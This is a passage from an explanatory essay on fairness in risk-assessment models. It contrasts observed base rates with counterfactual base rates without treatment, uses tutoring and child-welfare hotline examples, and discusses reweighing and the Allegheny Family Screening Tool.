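# Why equal observed base rates across groups need not mean equal base rates without treatment

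## What base rates are and how treatment changes them

A base rate is the share of a group that has some outcome, such as the share of students who fail a course, or the share of families reported to a child protection hotline who are reported again within six months. Researchers who study fairness in statistical prediction compare base rates across groups defined by sex, race or age, because several common standards of fairness cannot all hold at once when the rates differ.

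The comparison matters most for risk assessment instruments, models that score how likely a bad outcome is to help people decide whether to intervene. Hotline workers use them to decide which reports to investigate, and colleges use them to decide which students to offer help. Developers build these models from records of past cases, and in many of those cases somebody had already intervened. When the help worked, the record shows only a good outcome, just like the record of someone who never needed help. A model trained on such records therefore estimates risk under whatever mix of help people got. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that its estimates become unreliable when that mix changes.

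*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test fairness adjustments to an early warning system, which is software that flags students at risk of not finishing their programmes. Some of the outcomes in the data were partly the result of support programmes the college had run, but the researchers had no records of which students had received support.

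### Potential outcomes

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two kinds of base rate defined below, and the notation here largely follows it. Let A be the group a person belongs to. Let T be 1 if the person received the treatment and 0 if not. "Treatment" covers any intervention, such as a tutor, a child welfare investigation, or detention before trial. Let Y be the observed outcome, 1 if bad and 0 if good.

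Each person also has two potential outcomes. Y0 is what would happen to that person without treatment, and Y1 is what would happen with it. A student with Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0 would fail without a tutor and pass with one. Tutoring makes no difference to students who would pass either way or fail either way. If Y0 = 0 and Y1 = 1, the treatment itself causes the bad outcome. Liu and colleagues give a plausible example from criminal justice, where closer surveillance of people awaiting trial can lead to more violations of their release conditions.

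The observed outcome and the potential outcomes are tied together by the consistency equation:

Y = T·Y1 + (1 − T)·Y0

For a treated person, T is 1, so the second term drops out and Y equals Y1. For an untreated person, T is 0, so the first term drops out and Y equals Y0.

This rests on two assumptions. The first is that the treatment means one thing. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives a medical version, in which the choice of clinician or equipment should not alter the result once a patient is due to receive a treatment. If one tutor meets a student every week and another sends a single worksheet, "the outcome with a tutor" has no definite value. The second assumption is that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. It fails if a tutored student explains the material to a friend, because the friend's result without a tutor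 then depends on who else had one. Coston and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable in child welfare, because an investigation into one case is unlikely to affect another, and they give all the children in a family the same value of T.

Nobody sees both potential outcomes for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and illustrated it with a fourth grader who could spend a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. A test at the end of the year gives the child's score under one programme, but the score under the other never exists because the child cannot have the same year twice. Similarly, a school cannot look up Y0 for a student who had a tutor, however good its records are. It may still be able to estimate the average Y0 for a group, using other students and assumptions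 that it cannot fully test.

Missing potential outcomes are a different problem from selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the example of a lender, who learns whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan and so has no repayment data for refused applicants. A school has an exam result for every student, but some of the results are values of Y0 and the others are values of Y1. This problem is easier to overlook because the school's data has no blanks.

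### Two groups of students

Suppose a school has two groups of 1,000 students each, group A and group B. In each group, 400 students would fail an exam without a tutor. The school tutors only students who would otherwise fail, 250 of them in group A and 50 in group B. Of the students who are tutored, 80% pass.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would fail without a tutor (Y0 = 1) | 400 | 400 |
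| Receive a tutor (T = 1) | 250 | 50 |
| Pass because of the tutor | 200 | 40 |
| Fail despite the tutor | 50 | 10 |
| Fail with no tutor | 150 | 350 |
| All observed failures (Y = 1) | 200 | 360 |
| **Observed base rate** | **20%** | **36%** |
| **Counterfactual base rate** | **40%** | **40%** |

The last two rows show the two base rates this report compares. The observed base rate, P(Y=1 | A=a), is the share of group a that had the bad outcome under the treatments its members actually received. The counterfactual base rate, P(Y0=1 | A=a), is the share that would have the bad outcome if nobody in the group received treatment. "No treatment" is the usual baseline because decision makers normally want to know the risk without treatment. For example, a hotline worker wants to know what will happen to a child if no one investigates.

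The two rates can differ greatly. Coston and colleagues simulated a population in which they knew both potential outcomes for everyone. If no one were treated, 40% would have the bad outcome, compared with 4% if everyone were. About 55% received treatment, and the observed rate was 17%.

Observational parity means that observed base rates are equal across groups (Y is independent of A). Counterfactual parity means that counterfactual base rates are equal across groups (Y0 is independent of A). In the tutoring example, counterfactual parity holds and observational parity fails. The tutors account for the entire gap of 16 percentage points in exam results, but an administrator who had only those results might well conclude that group Y had weaker students.

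Observed rates can also be equal when the rates without tutoring differ. Suppose group Y is unchanged but 560 students in group X would fail without help. Tutoring the same 250 students still produces 200 extra passes, so 360 students in group X fail, as many as in group Y. Observed failure is now 36% in both groups, while the rates without tutoring are 56% and 40%. The exam results look equal because tutoring has offset the greater need in group X. The balance condition is an equation that specifies exactly when equal observed rates do imply equal counterfactual ones.

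The observed rates in the table could also arise if tutoring worked better for one group than the other. Coston and colleagues imagine a classroom where the school assigns a tutor without regard to gender, but the tutor is effective only with boys. Similarly, if 250 would-be failures in each group get a tutor, and tutoring works for 80% of them in group X and 16% in group Y, it prevents 200 failures in group X and 40 in group Y. The observed failure rates are again 20% and 36%.

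Counterfactual parity is easy to confuse with the better-known idea of counterfactual fairness. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, counterfactual fairness comes from Kusner and colleagues and considers what a model would predict if a person's sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, were different. Counterfactual parity leaves everyone in their own group and changes only the treatment. The difference matters partly because people dispute whether it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race or sex. Holland argues that a cause must be something a person could have been exposed to or not, so schooling can cause a student's test score but race or gender cannot. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, add the practical objection that a child welfare worker should not decide whether to investigate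 based on the danger a child would face if the child were of another race.

### Biased treatment assignment

In the original example, students who would fail without a tutor have a 62.5% chance (250 in 400) of getting one in group X, but only a 12.5% chance (50 in 400) in group Y. Treatment assignment is therefore biased, meaning that people with the same Y0 have different chances of treatment depending on their group. Formally, T depends on A given Y0. Students who would pass anyway never get a tutor in either group, so the bias affects only students who need one.

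Mishler and colleagues name the relevant quantities in their own tutoring example. The "need rate" is the share of a group that would fail without a tutor, which is the counterfactual base rate. The "opportunity rate" is the chance that a student who needs a tutor gets one. The "intervention strength" is the chance that a student who would fail without a tutor would pass with one. Groups X and Y have the same need rate, 40%, but very different opportunity rates. Their intervention strength is 80% if the tutors would have been equally effective with the students they didn't reach. If the strength were zero, the bias would not affect the exam results, because tutoring would not help any student pass.

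Bias in this sense is not the same as a difference in overall treatment rates. Suppose two other groups have 1,000 students each, and 600 students in the first and 200 in the second would fail without a tutor. If the school tutors half of those students in each group, the overall treatment rates are 30% and 10%, but there is no bias because students with equal need have equal chances of getting a tutor. If the school instead tutors 100 of those students in each group, both overall rates are 10%, but a student in need has a one in six chance of getting a tutor in the first group and a one in two chance in the second.

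Foster care is a real case where the distinction matters. In the United States, about 10% of Black children spend time in foster care, compared with 5% of white children. In *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues observe that such a gap raises concerns about discrimination but might also reflect differences in need. The comparison therefore has to be between children in equal danger. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, using more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations from Michigan. They estimated placement rates for children with the same potential for further maltreatment if left at home, which is Y0 when the treatment is foster care placement. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in placement than calls about white children with the same potential. This difference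 is biased assignment, which the raw figures of 10% and 5% could not have established.

Treatment assignment can be biased even if nobody meant to favour one group. In another classroom that Coston and colleagues describe, only boys receive tutoring because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice.

### Demographic parity

Both parities above concern people's outcomes, while demographic parity, perhaps the most familiar fairness standard, concerns a model's predictions. It requires P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) to be the same for every group, where Ŷ is the prediction and Ŷ=1 means that the model flags someone as high risk. The definition doesn't involve the outcome, so Valdrighi and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their study of missing outcomes. (They call equal base rates "qualification parity".) A school that flagged 28% of group X and 28% of group Y by drawing lots would satisfy demographic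 parity, but its list would be no use for finding students who need help.

Coston and colleagues describe a further requirement, prediction-prevalence parity, which a model meets when the share of each group it flags equals the share that has the outcome. Such a model can satisfy demographic parity only if the groups' base rates are equal.

For the same students, whether a model satisfies demographic parity then depends on which base rate it has to match. A model that matches observed failure flags 20% of group X and 36% of group Y, which violates demographic parity. A model that matches failure without a tutor flags 40% of each group, which satisfies it. Some fairness methods use this connection between base rates and flag rates by adjusting the training data before anyone fits a model. Reweighing, for instance, weights past records so that group and observed outcome are independent, in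 the hope that a model trained on the weighted records will flag the groups at similar rates.

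## The case for equalising observed rates

Anyone with the school's exam results and a list of who belongs to which group can calculate that 20% of group X and 36% of group Y failed. Everyone who does this will get the same answer, without needing a theory of what tutoring does. The failure rate without tutoring is harder to agree on because a school has to estimate it, usually by assuming that its records include everything that influenced both who got a tutor and who would have failed without one. Coston and colleagues call this assumption untestable, and a critic can always suggest something the records left out.

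Regulators already rely on figures that outsiders can check in this way. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of software that employers use in hiring decisions. The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, and under the "four-fifths rule" in US discrimination law it should be at least 0.8. If the school let everyone who passed the exam into an advanced course, it would select 80% of group X and 64% of group Y. The ratio would be 0.8, which just satisfies the rule. Base rates measure what happens to people rather than decisions about them, but an auditor can calculate them by counting too.

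Observed rates are also available when nobody recorded who got help, as at the Ontario college in the *Fairness Theatre* study. Researchers could compare how many students in each group failed to finish, but they could not estimate how many would have failed to finish without support.

### Bias in the records

These points are reasons to look at observed rates, and *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a reason to equalise them. It describes an employment bureau that wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs. The bureau's records count a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, but companies have systematically favoured white men for senior positions. A model trained on these records would continue to favour them. The gap in hiring rates partly reflects this favouritism, so the bureau has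 good reason to remove the gap before training a model.

Records can mislead even when nobody has discriminated. In another of Kamiran and Calders' examples, researchers survey hospital patients in different regions, and the one who covers Eindhoven is quicker than the others to diagnose anxiety. This makes Eindhoven's patients look unusually anxious in the data. Equalising the rates makes sense here if the gap is more likely to come from differences between the researchers than from differences between the patients.

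Records sometimes miss a group's cases. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) discusses postpartum depression in the United States, where doctors are less likely to screen mothers from racial and ethnic minorities. Fewer diagnoses can make these mothers look less at risk than they are. Equalising the recorded rates would raise their predicted risk, which may partly correct the error.

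A supporter could make a similar argument about the tutoring example. Unequal tutoring caused the whole gap in results, but a model trained on those results would learn that students in group Y are more likely to fail. Someone might then use its scores to keep them out of the advanced course. Equalising the failure rates would stop the model from learning that difference.

The law sometimes forbids using a difference between groups even when the records are accurate. Kamiran and Calders give the example of car insurance, where male drivers have historically had more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less. Kamiran and Calders still think equal rates are often too strict a requirement. They would let an insurer turn down more men than women if the men had had more accidents, because the insurer would be judging each driver's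 own history.

### Pure prediction

Some decisions have no effect on the outcome. Coston and colleagues call this a "pure prediction" setting, a term they take from Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose the school has to book places for students who will need to resit the exam. Booking a place doesn't change anyone's result in the first exam. If T now stands for booking a place, Y1 equals Y0 for every student, and the consistency equation becomes:

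Y = T·Y0 + (1 − T)·Y0 = Y0

The observed base rate then equals the counterfactual base rate, no matter which students the school booked places for. Observational parity and counterfactual parity are therefore the same condition, even if the school assigned places in a biased way.

Tutoring still affects the results in this example, but the school has no reason to subtract its effect. If the school goes on tutoring as before, it should expect about 200 resits in group X and 360 in group Y. If it planned for the 40% who would fail without tutors, it would book 240 places too many. The school should therefore use the observed rate if it only wants to predict resits, but it would need a separate reason to equalise that rate across the groups.

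### How reweighing works

Reweighing equalises the observed rates in a set of training records without changing any of the records. Kamiran and Calders give each record a weight that depends only on the person's group and outcome:

weight = P(A=a) · P(Y=y) / P(A=a, Y=y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were independent. The denominator is the share that actually has it. The weight is therefore above 1 for combinations that are rarer than independence would imply, and below 1 for those that are more common.

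In the tutoring example, each group makes up half of the 2,000 students, and 560 students (28%) failed. If group and result were independent, 0.5 × 0.28 = 14% of all students would be group X students who failed. The actual share is 10% (200 of 2,000), so each of these records gets a weight of 0.14 / 0.10 = 1.4. The other weights are calculated the same way.

| | Students | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
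|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, failed | 200 | 14% | 10% | 1.4 | 280 |
| Group X, passed | 800 | 36% | 40% | 0.9 | 720 |
| Group Y, failed | 360 | 14% | 18% | about 0.78 | 280 |
| Group Y, passed | 640 | 36% | 32% | 1.125 | 720 |

Both groups now have 280 weighted failures out of 1,000, so both have an observed failure rate of 28%. The overall rate is still 28%.

Kamiran and Calders also tested a more intrusive method, which they call "massaging", that changes the recorded outcomes. Under their formula, the school would have to relabel 80 passes in group X as failures and 80 failures in group Y as passes. Reweighing reaches the same rates without changing any student's result, so an auditor can recalculate the weights from the original records. If a model cannot use weights, a developer can get much the same effect by duplicating some records and dropping others.

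### What a model learns from weighted records

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, and the weights change how much each error counts. Underestimating the risk of a group X student who failed now counts 1.4 times as much as before, while the same error for a group Y student counts only 0.78 times as much. If group were the model's only input, it would learn to predict a 28% risk for everyone.

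Real models also use information such as attendance and earlier marks. For logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, Ionescu and colleagues give a formula for what reweighing does. It shifts the log-odds of the bad outcome for everyone in group a by

logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | A=a)

where logit p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The formula holds for large samples when the model includes group membership, has the right form and has no penalty on its coefficients. In the tutoring example the shift is +0.44 for group X and −0.37 for group Y. A group X student whose predicted risk was 40% moves up to about 51%, and a group Y student at 55% moves down to about 46%. If the school flags everyone above 50%, the first student gains a flag and the second loses one.

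Reweighing encourages demographic parity because these shifts bring the groups' flag rates closer together. It can't guarantee parity, because only students near the cutoff gain or lose a flag. A group Y student at 95% falls to about 93% and is still flagged. If the other information separates strong students from weak ones very well, few students are near the cutoff and much of the gap remains.

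Leaving the group out of the model doesn't solve the problem either, since other information can stand in for it. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on US census records to predict who had a high income. When the tree could use sex, its rate of high-income predictions was 16.48 percentage points higher for men than for women. When it could not, the gap was 16.65 points. They claim only that training a model on adjusted data is "likely" to reduce its discrimination. In their tests on unaltered records, reweighing kept accuracy high, but massaging gave a better balance of accuracy and parity.

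Equalising flag rates also reduces accuracy if the recorded outcomes are right. Kamiran and Calders worked out the smallest possible loss of accuracy for a model that starts with perfect predictions. If the total number of flags stays the same, this loss is twice the product of the two groups' shares of the population, multiplied by the gap removed. For the school, the loss is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 16, or 8 percentage points. The model would have to flag 80 students in group X who pass and miss 80 in group Y who fail. Whether these count as real mistakes depends on how far one trusts the records, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels.

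### Reweighing in 2026

Reweighing is now a standard tool. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes it, and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares a newer way of choosing weights with the original formula. The main practical limit of reweighing is that it requires retraining the model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, points out that organisations often can't do this because they buy their models from a vendor.

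The documentation for another library, Holistic AI, goes too far in stating that training on the weighted data ensures a model "free from discrimination". Ionescu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which every recorded outcome was correct. They ran 3,000 repetitions of six scenarios, with 10,000 people in each. One group always had a base rate of about 10%, while the other had a rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5% and made up either a fifth or half of the population. They trained models with and without the weights and compared the models' predictions for people whose data had not been used in training.

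With logistic regression, reweighing cut the gap in positive predictions from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when the second group had the higher base rate. The gap in missed cases also shrank, but partly because the model missed more cases in the higher-risk group. When that group was a minority, the share of its cases missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. This increase accounted for roughly three quarters of the reduction in the gap. The minority was affected most because the overall base rate is always closer to the larger group's, so the smaller group's predictions have to change more.

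The same pattern appeared in all six types of model tested, with the share of minority cases missed rising by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. These results are strong evidence against using reweighing when the records are accurate and the aim is to find people at risk. They are not evidence against it when the records understate one group's risk, because the simulations did not include such records.

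*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from real records. The study used 366,825 episodes of outpatient medication treatment for opioid addiction in the United States, and trained four types of model to predict which patients would drop out early. The recorded dropout rate was about 60% for Black patients and 53% for white patients. Among patients who did not drop out, the uncorrected models wrongly predicted dropout more often for Black patients than for white patients, by 25 to 30 percentage points depending on the model. Reweighing reduced this gap to between 1.4 and 4.5 points, averaged over ten runs.

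Wang and colleagues consider reweighing a reasonable first option for developers who can retrain their models. But they found that all three correction methods they tested, including reweighing, often narrowed a gap by raising the error rate for at least one group. Their main measures were error rates, so the study shows less about whether reweighing narrows gaps in the rate of positive predictions. They measured errors against the recorded outcome, which extra support from a clinic may have changed for some patients.

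### The outcome that matters

The case for equalising observed rates assumes that the recorded outcome, once corrected for recording bias, is the one the decision-maker cares about. This is true for a school booking resits, which needs to know who will fail under the teaching and tutoring that students actually get. The assumption is less certain in hiring, where Narla cites a study in which data with equalised base rates looked fair on the usual measures but an audit study still revealed a disparity.

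A school deciding whom to tutor wants to know who would fail without a tutor, but exam results don't show that. Reweighing gives the 200 students in group X who passed because of a tutor the same weight, 0.9, as classmates who would have passed anyway. In Coston and colleagues' simulation, reweighing made equal counterfactual rates unequal.

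## The case for equalising the rates expected without treatment

Coston and colleagues argue that anyone using a risk score to decide whether to intervene is in the same position as a school choosing whom to tutor. The decision-maker needs to know the risk without intervention, because that is the risk intervention might reduce. A model that predicts observed outcomes gives a different estimate, because those outcomes already include the benefit of past help.

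The two estimates differ most for the people whom treatment has helped most. Suppose a school has tutored nearly every student with poor attendance, and nearly all of them passed. In its records, poor attendance would then be associated with passing. A model trained on those records would rate such students as low risk, and the more effective the tutoring was, the more the model would underestimate their risk without it. If the school stopped tutoring them because of that rating, many would fail.

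Including whether someone had a tutor as an input to the model doesn't fix this. When Coston and colleagues added treatment as an input in their simulation, the model still severely underestimated the risk that treated people would have faced without treatment. They recommend modelling Y0 directly, by training only on people who went untreated. This again relies on the untestable assumption that the records leave out nothing important, and it also requires that every kind of case had some chance of going untreated.

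The no-treatment baseline suits decisions that depend on how much danger someone is in. Mishler and colleagues point out that child welfare call screeners must send a case for investigation whenever a child appears to be in danger, regardless of whether intervening is likely to help. A school with 50 tutors has no such duty, and might assign them to the students who would gain most rather than to those who would fail either way. Coston and colleagues accept this distinction and say that their measures fit decisions aimed at the riskiest cases, although their method could be adapted to decisions aimed at those who would benefit most.

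Even a good estimate of Y0 may not lead to better results. Liu and colleagues, including Coston, want organisations to judge a risk score by what changes when people use it. They cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout had little or no effect on students' success.

Coston and colleagues argue that if decision makers need to know the risk without treatment, any fairness standard that refers to outcomes should refer to that same risk. On this view, groups X and Y in the first tutoring example already have equal base rates, and equal exam results would show equal need only if the balance condition held.

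### A classroom where only boys have tutors

Coston and colleagues illustrate the problem with the classroom where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Every student who has a tutor passes. The teachers check a model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor. They compare its false positive rates for boys and girls, meaning the share of passing students in each group whom the model had flagged.

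Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without a tutor. The model flags exactly those 80 students. Twenty of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass, so 80 boys pass. The model had flagged 20 of those 80, so its false positive rate for boys is 25%. All 40 flagged girls fail, so its false positive rate for girls is zero. The model appears biased against boys, even though it made no mistakes about who needed help.

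To remove this apparent bias, a teacher would have to take the flags away from the 20 boys who passed because of tutoring. If the flags decided who got a tutor next time, those boys would fail. The false positive rate measured against Y0 is zero for both sexes, so no correction is needed.

The same thing can happen when the school hands out tutors fairly. In another classroom, boys and girls have an equal chance of getting a tutor, but the tutor only knows how to help boys. If half of the 40 at-risk boys and half of the 40 at-risk girls get this tutor, 20 boys pass and all 40 girls fail. The false positive rates are again 25% for boys and zero for girls.

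Mishler and colleagues give an example where this kind of error harms the group with the greater need. In their simulated school district, 40% of a minority group and 20% of the majority would fail without a tutor. Of the students who need a tutor, 60% in the minority and 40% in the majority already have one. The district then adopts a tool that looks fair by observed results, because in both groups it flags 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass.

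Suppose tutoring works for 80% of the students who need it. Then 48% of minority students in need (0.6 × 0.8) have passed thanks to a tutor, and the tool flags them at the lower rate. Provided that its flags depend only on exam results, the share of minority students in need whom it flags is:

0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.1 ≈ 46%

For the majority, 32% of students in need passed because of a tutor, and the same calculation gives about 58% of students in need flagged. If the district now tutors exactly the flagged students, a minority student in need has a 46% chance of getting a tutor, down from 60%, while the chance for a majority student in need rises from 40% to 58%. Mishler and colleagues found that the minority group ends up worse off than before whenever tutoring works for more than half of those who need it.

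### Hotline calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues tested whether the choice of baseline matters with real records, using more than 30,000 calls to the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each record had over 1,000 pieces of information about the call and the people named in it. The treatment was an investigation, so the baseline was no investigation. The outcome was another report to the hotline within six months, called a re-referral.

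They trained two random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. One was trained on the observed outcomes of all the calls, and the other only on calls the county had not investigated, so that it would estimate Y0.

The ranking of the two models depended on how the researchers tested them. Against observed outcomes, the observed-outcome model looked better, and the Y0 model seemed to overestimate risk. On uninvestigated calls alone, the two performed about equally well. When the researchers used doubly robust estimation to estimate Y0 for every call, the Y0 model performed better. In this test the observed-outcome model underestimated risk, because its predictions counted families as safe even when an investigation had helped to make them safe.

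That last test still relies on estimates, so Coston and colleagues also compared the models with social workers' later decisions. After an investigation, a social worker may offer the family services or place a child outside the home. If social workers judge risk competently, the children they place should have been at the highest risk and those in uninvestigated cases at the lowest. The Y0 model's scores followed this order. The other model classified more cases as high-risk among uninvestigated families than in any other group.

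| | Observed-outcome model | Y0 model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, out-of-home placement | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, services | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Placed cases caught when half of calls are investigated | just over 50% | 73% | 50% |

AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that had the outcome than to a randomly chosen case that did not. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than tossing a coin. The observed-outcome model did slightly worse than that for placement (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.49) and much worse for services. The county was investigating about half of all hotline calls. If it had investigated the half that the observed-outcome model scored highest, it would have missed nearly half of the cases that ended in placement (third row).

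These comparisons support the argument, with some reservations. An AUROC of 0.62 is modest, and neither model was designed to predict placement. The test also assumes that the same factors raise a family's risk with and without an investigation. Officials decide on placement, so a model that predicts their decisions may reproduce their mistakes.

Coston and colleagues also checked calibration by race. A model is well calibrated if, among cases it scores at about 30%, about 30% have the outcome. The Y0 model appeared poorly calibrated by race when checked against observed outcomes. Black families were more likely to be investigated, which lowered their risk of re-referral, so the model's estimates of their untreated risk looked too high. When checked against estimated Y0, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the observed-outcome model underestimated risk for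 both. An auditor with only the observed outcomes would have rejected the better model as unfair. This is evidence about how to measure fairness rather than about equalising base rates, which already matched by race in these data.

### The county's own tool

The study appeared in January 2020, and its models were built for research. The county has used its own tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016. It gives call screeners a score from 1 to 20, and its first version combined two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The other predicted whether a child whose case the county had not investigated would be reported again, which made it close to a model of Y0. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores.

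The county had dropped the second model, which predicted new referrals, before the study came out. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that repeated reports are a weak sign of serious abuse, since a custody dispute can lead to many calls. Referral was also the most racially disproportionate step, so the model tended to overrepresent Black children. Screeners also found its high-scoring cases less convincing, and a check against children's hospital visits for injuries suggested that it added nothing to the removal model.

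Most of these objections apply equally to the re-referral outcome in the 2020 study. They show how hard it can be to find a good outcome to use with the no-treatment baseline, but they don't refute the baseline itself. The county can record a removal only in a case it has investigated, so Coston and colleagues could not use removal to estimate the risk without an investigation. Vaithianathan and colleagues trained the second version of the tool on 32,224 records of children whose cases the county had investigated and tested it on another 13,577, so it estimates the risk of removal given an investigation. It predicted removal with an AUROC of about 0.76, well above the Y0 model's 0.62, as expected because it was trained to predict removal.

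A model that predicts removal may reflect how officials respond to families rather than how much danger the children are in, as Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge. In their hospital check, the odds of a later visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children in the tool's high-risk category as for other children. The ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for others, so a high score was a weaker sign of injury for Black children.

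The tool is now in its third version. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it still predicted removal within two years. If the score was 18 or more and a child under 16 was in the home, the software selected an investigation by default, though supervisors could overrule it and regularly did. In October 2026 the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), still described the tool as in use and called the score an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" within two years, which is broader than removal.

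The most direct evidence on the tool's effects by race comes from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They compared the gap between Black and white children before and after the tool was introduced. As a comparison group, they used reports that the county must investigate by law. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a separate evaluation by Stanford researchers, which found a smaller and statistically insignificant reduction of 32% in the overall investigation gap.

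These studies suggest that the tool has made treatment more even between children with similar scores. They don't establish that children with the same Y0 now have the same chance of an investigation, because the score estimates something else. Concerns about the tool also extend beyond race. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool might discriminate against families with disabilities.

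### Why the group stays fixed

Using Y0 differs from Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, which imagines changing a person's group rather than the treatment. Coston and colleagues reject counterfactual fairness for risk assessment because it can deny people the help they need. They describe a girl who is likely to fail because her parents or previous teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school treated her as though she had been male all along, it might conclude that she would pass and give her no tutor. But her Y0 is 1 whatever the reason she would fail without a tutor, and Coston and colleagues think the school must give her one precisely because discrimination has put her at risk.

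They also object on technical grounds to estimating what would happen if someone's group were different. The assumptions needed either rule out important information, such as a family's previous contact with child welfare, or require a complete causal model. They don't think anyone knows enough about child welfare to write that model.

Silva (2024), who helped create counterfactual fairness, disputes the claim that it amounts to demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions, in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. His counterexample can be put in terms of exam marks. Suppose marks follow a bell curve for each sex, and a school scores students by how many standard deviations they are above or below the average for their own sex. Boys and girls then have the same spread of scores, so demographic parity holds. This is not enough for counterfactual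 fairness, which requires that a particular girl would have had the same score if she had been a boy. That depends on the correlation between the marks students get and the marks they would have got as the other sex, which no data can reveal because nobody has both marks.

Counterfactual parity does not require any such correlation. It compares the average Y0 in one group with the average in another, and a school could in principle measure both by withholding tutors from a random sample of students.

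A supporter of counterfactual fairness could answer the example of the girl with the versions of the standard that Silva points to, which follow only some of the paths by which group membership affects a person. Developers then have to judge which effects a prediction should ignore. A school could decide that its predictions should reflect the effect of past discrimination on a student's need for help, and the girl would get her tutor. The school would still have to model how that discrimination had affected her, so the technical objection would remain.

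### Ways to equalise

A counterfactual base rate is a fact about a population. If 560 of the 1,000 students in group X would fail without a tutor, changing the school's records will not reduce that number to 400. The school might lower it by teaching group X better, but a developer who wants to equalise the rates can change only the training data or the model.

If 40% of each group would fail without a tutor, a developer who aims at counterfactual parity should keep the balance between the groups as it is and focus on estimating Y0 well.

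If the rates are 56% and 40%, as in the second tutoring example, the developer could apply the reweighing formula with Y0 in place of Y. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate is 48%. Students in group X who would fail without a tutor get a weight of 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86, and those in group Y get 0.48 / 0.40, or 1.2. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 48%. The developer would have to estimate Y0 for every student who had a tutor, so the weights could be no more reliable than those estimates.

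Even with perfect estimates, the weights would hide a real difference in need. If the resulting model flagged the 48% of each group at greatest risk, it would miss 80 students in group X who would fail without a tutor and flag 80 in group Y who would pass without one.

The alternative is to adjust the model. Mishler and colleagues developed a method that corrects a model's output after training instead of constraining the model during training. It changes some of an existing tool's flags at random, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and original flag. Unlike reweighing, it doesn't require retraining the model, so it also works on a tool bought from a vendor.

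Mishler and colleagues use their method to equalise error rates measured against Y0. They prefer this to equal flag rates because, if decision makers rely only on the flags, equal error rates give people with the same Y0 the same chance of treatment in every group. Equal flag rates don't guarantee that. In the example with 48% flagged, a student who needed a tutor would have an 86% chance of a flag in group X and a 100% chance in group Y.

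Coston and colleagues likewise say that equal base rates may be the wrong aim where groups differ in need, and that equal precision or equal error rates may be more suitable. They therefore argue for counterfactual parity, which compares the rates expected without treatment, only for people who want equal base rates when deciding whom to help.

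## When equal observed rates imply equal rates without treatment

A school that wants to compare need across groups may have only exam results to use. If two groups fail at the same rate, their need is equal only if tutoring prevented failure for the same share of students in each group. That share is the whole difference between a group's observed failure rate and the rate it would have had without tutoring.

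### The identity

The consistency equation is Y = T·Y1 + (1 − T)·Y0. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain T gives:

Y = Y0 − T·(Y0 − Y1)

The subtracted term is 0 for an untreated person. For a treated person, it is 1 if the treatment prevented a bad outcome, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it caused one.

Averaging both sides over everyone in group a gives:

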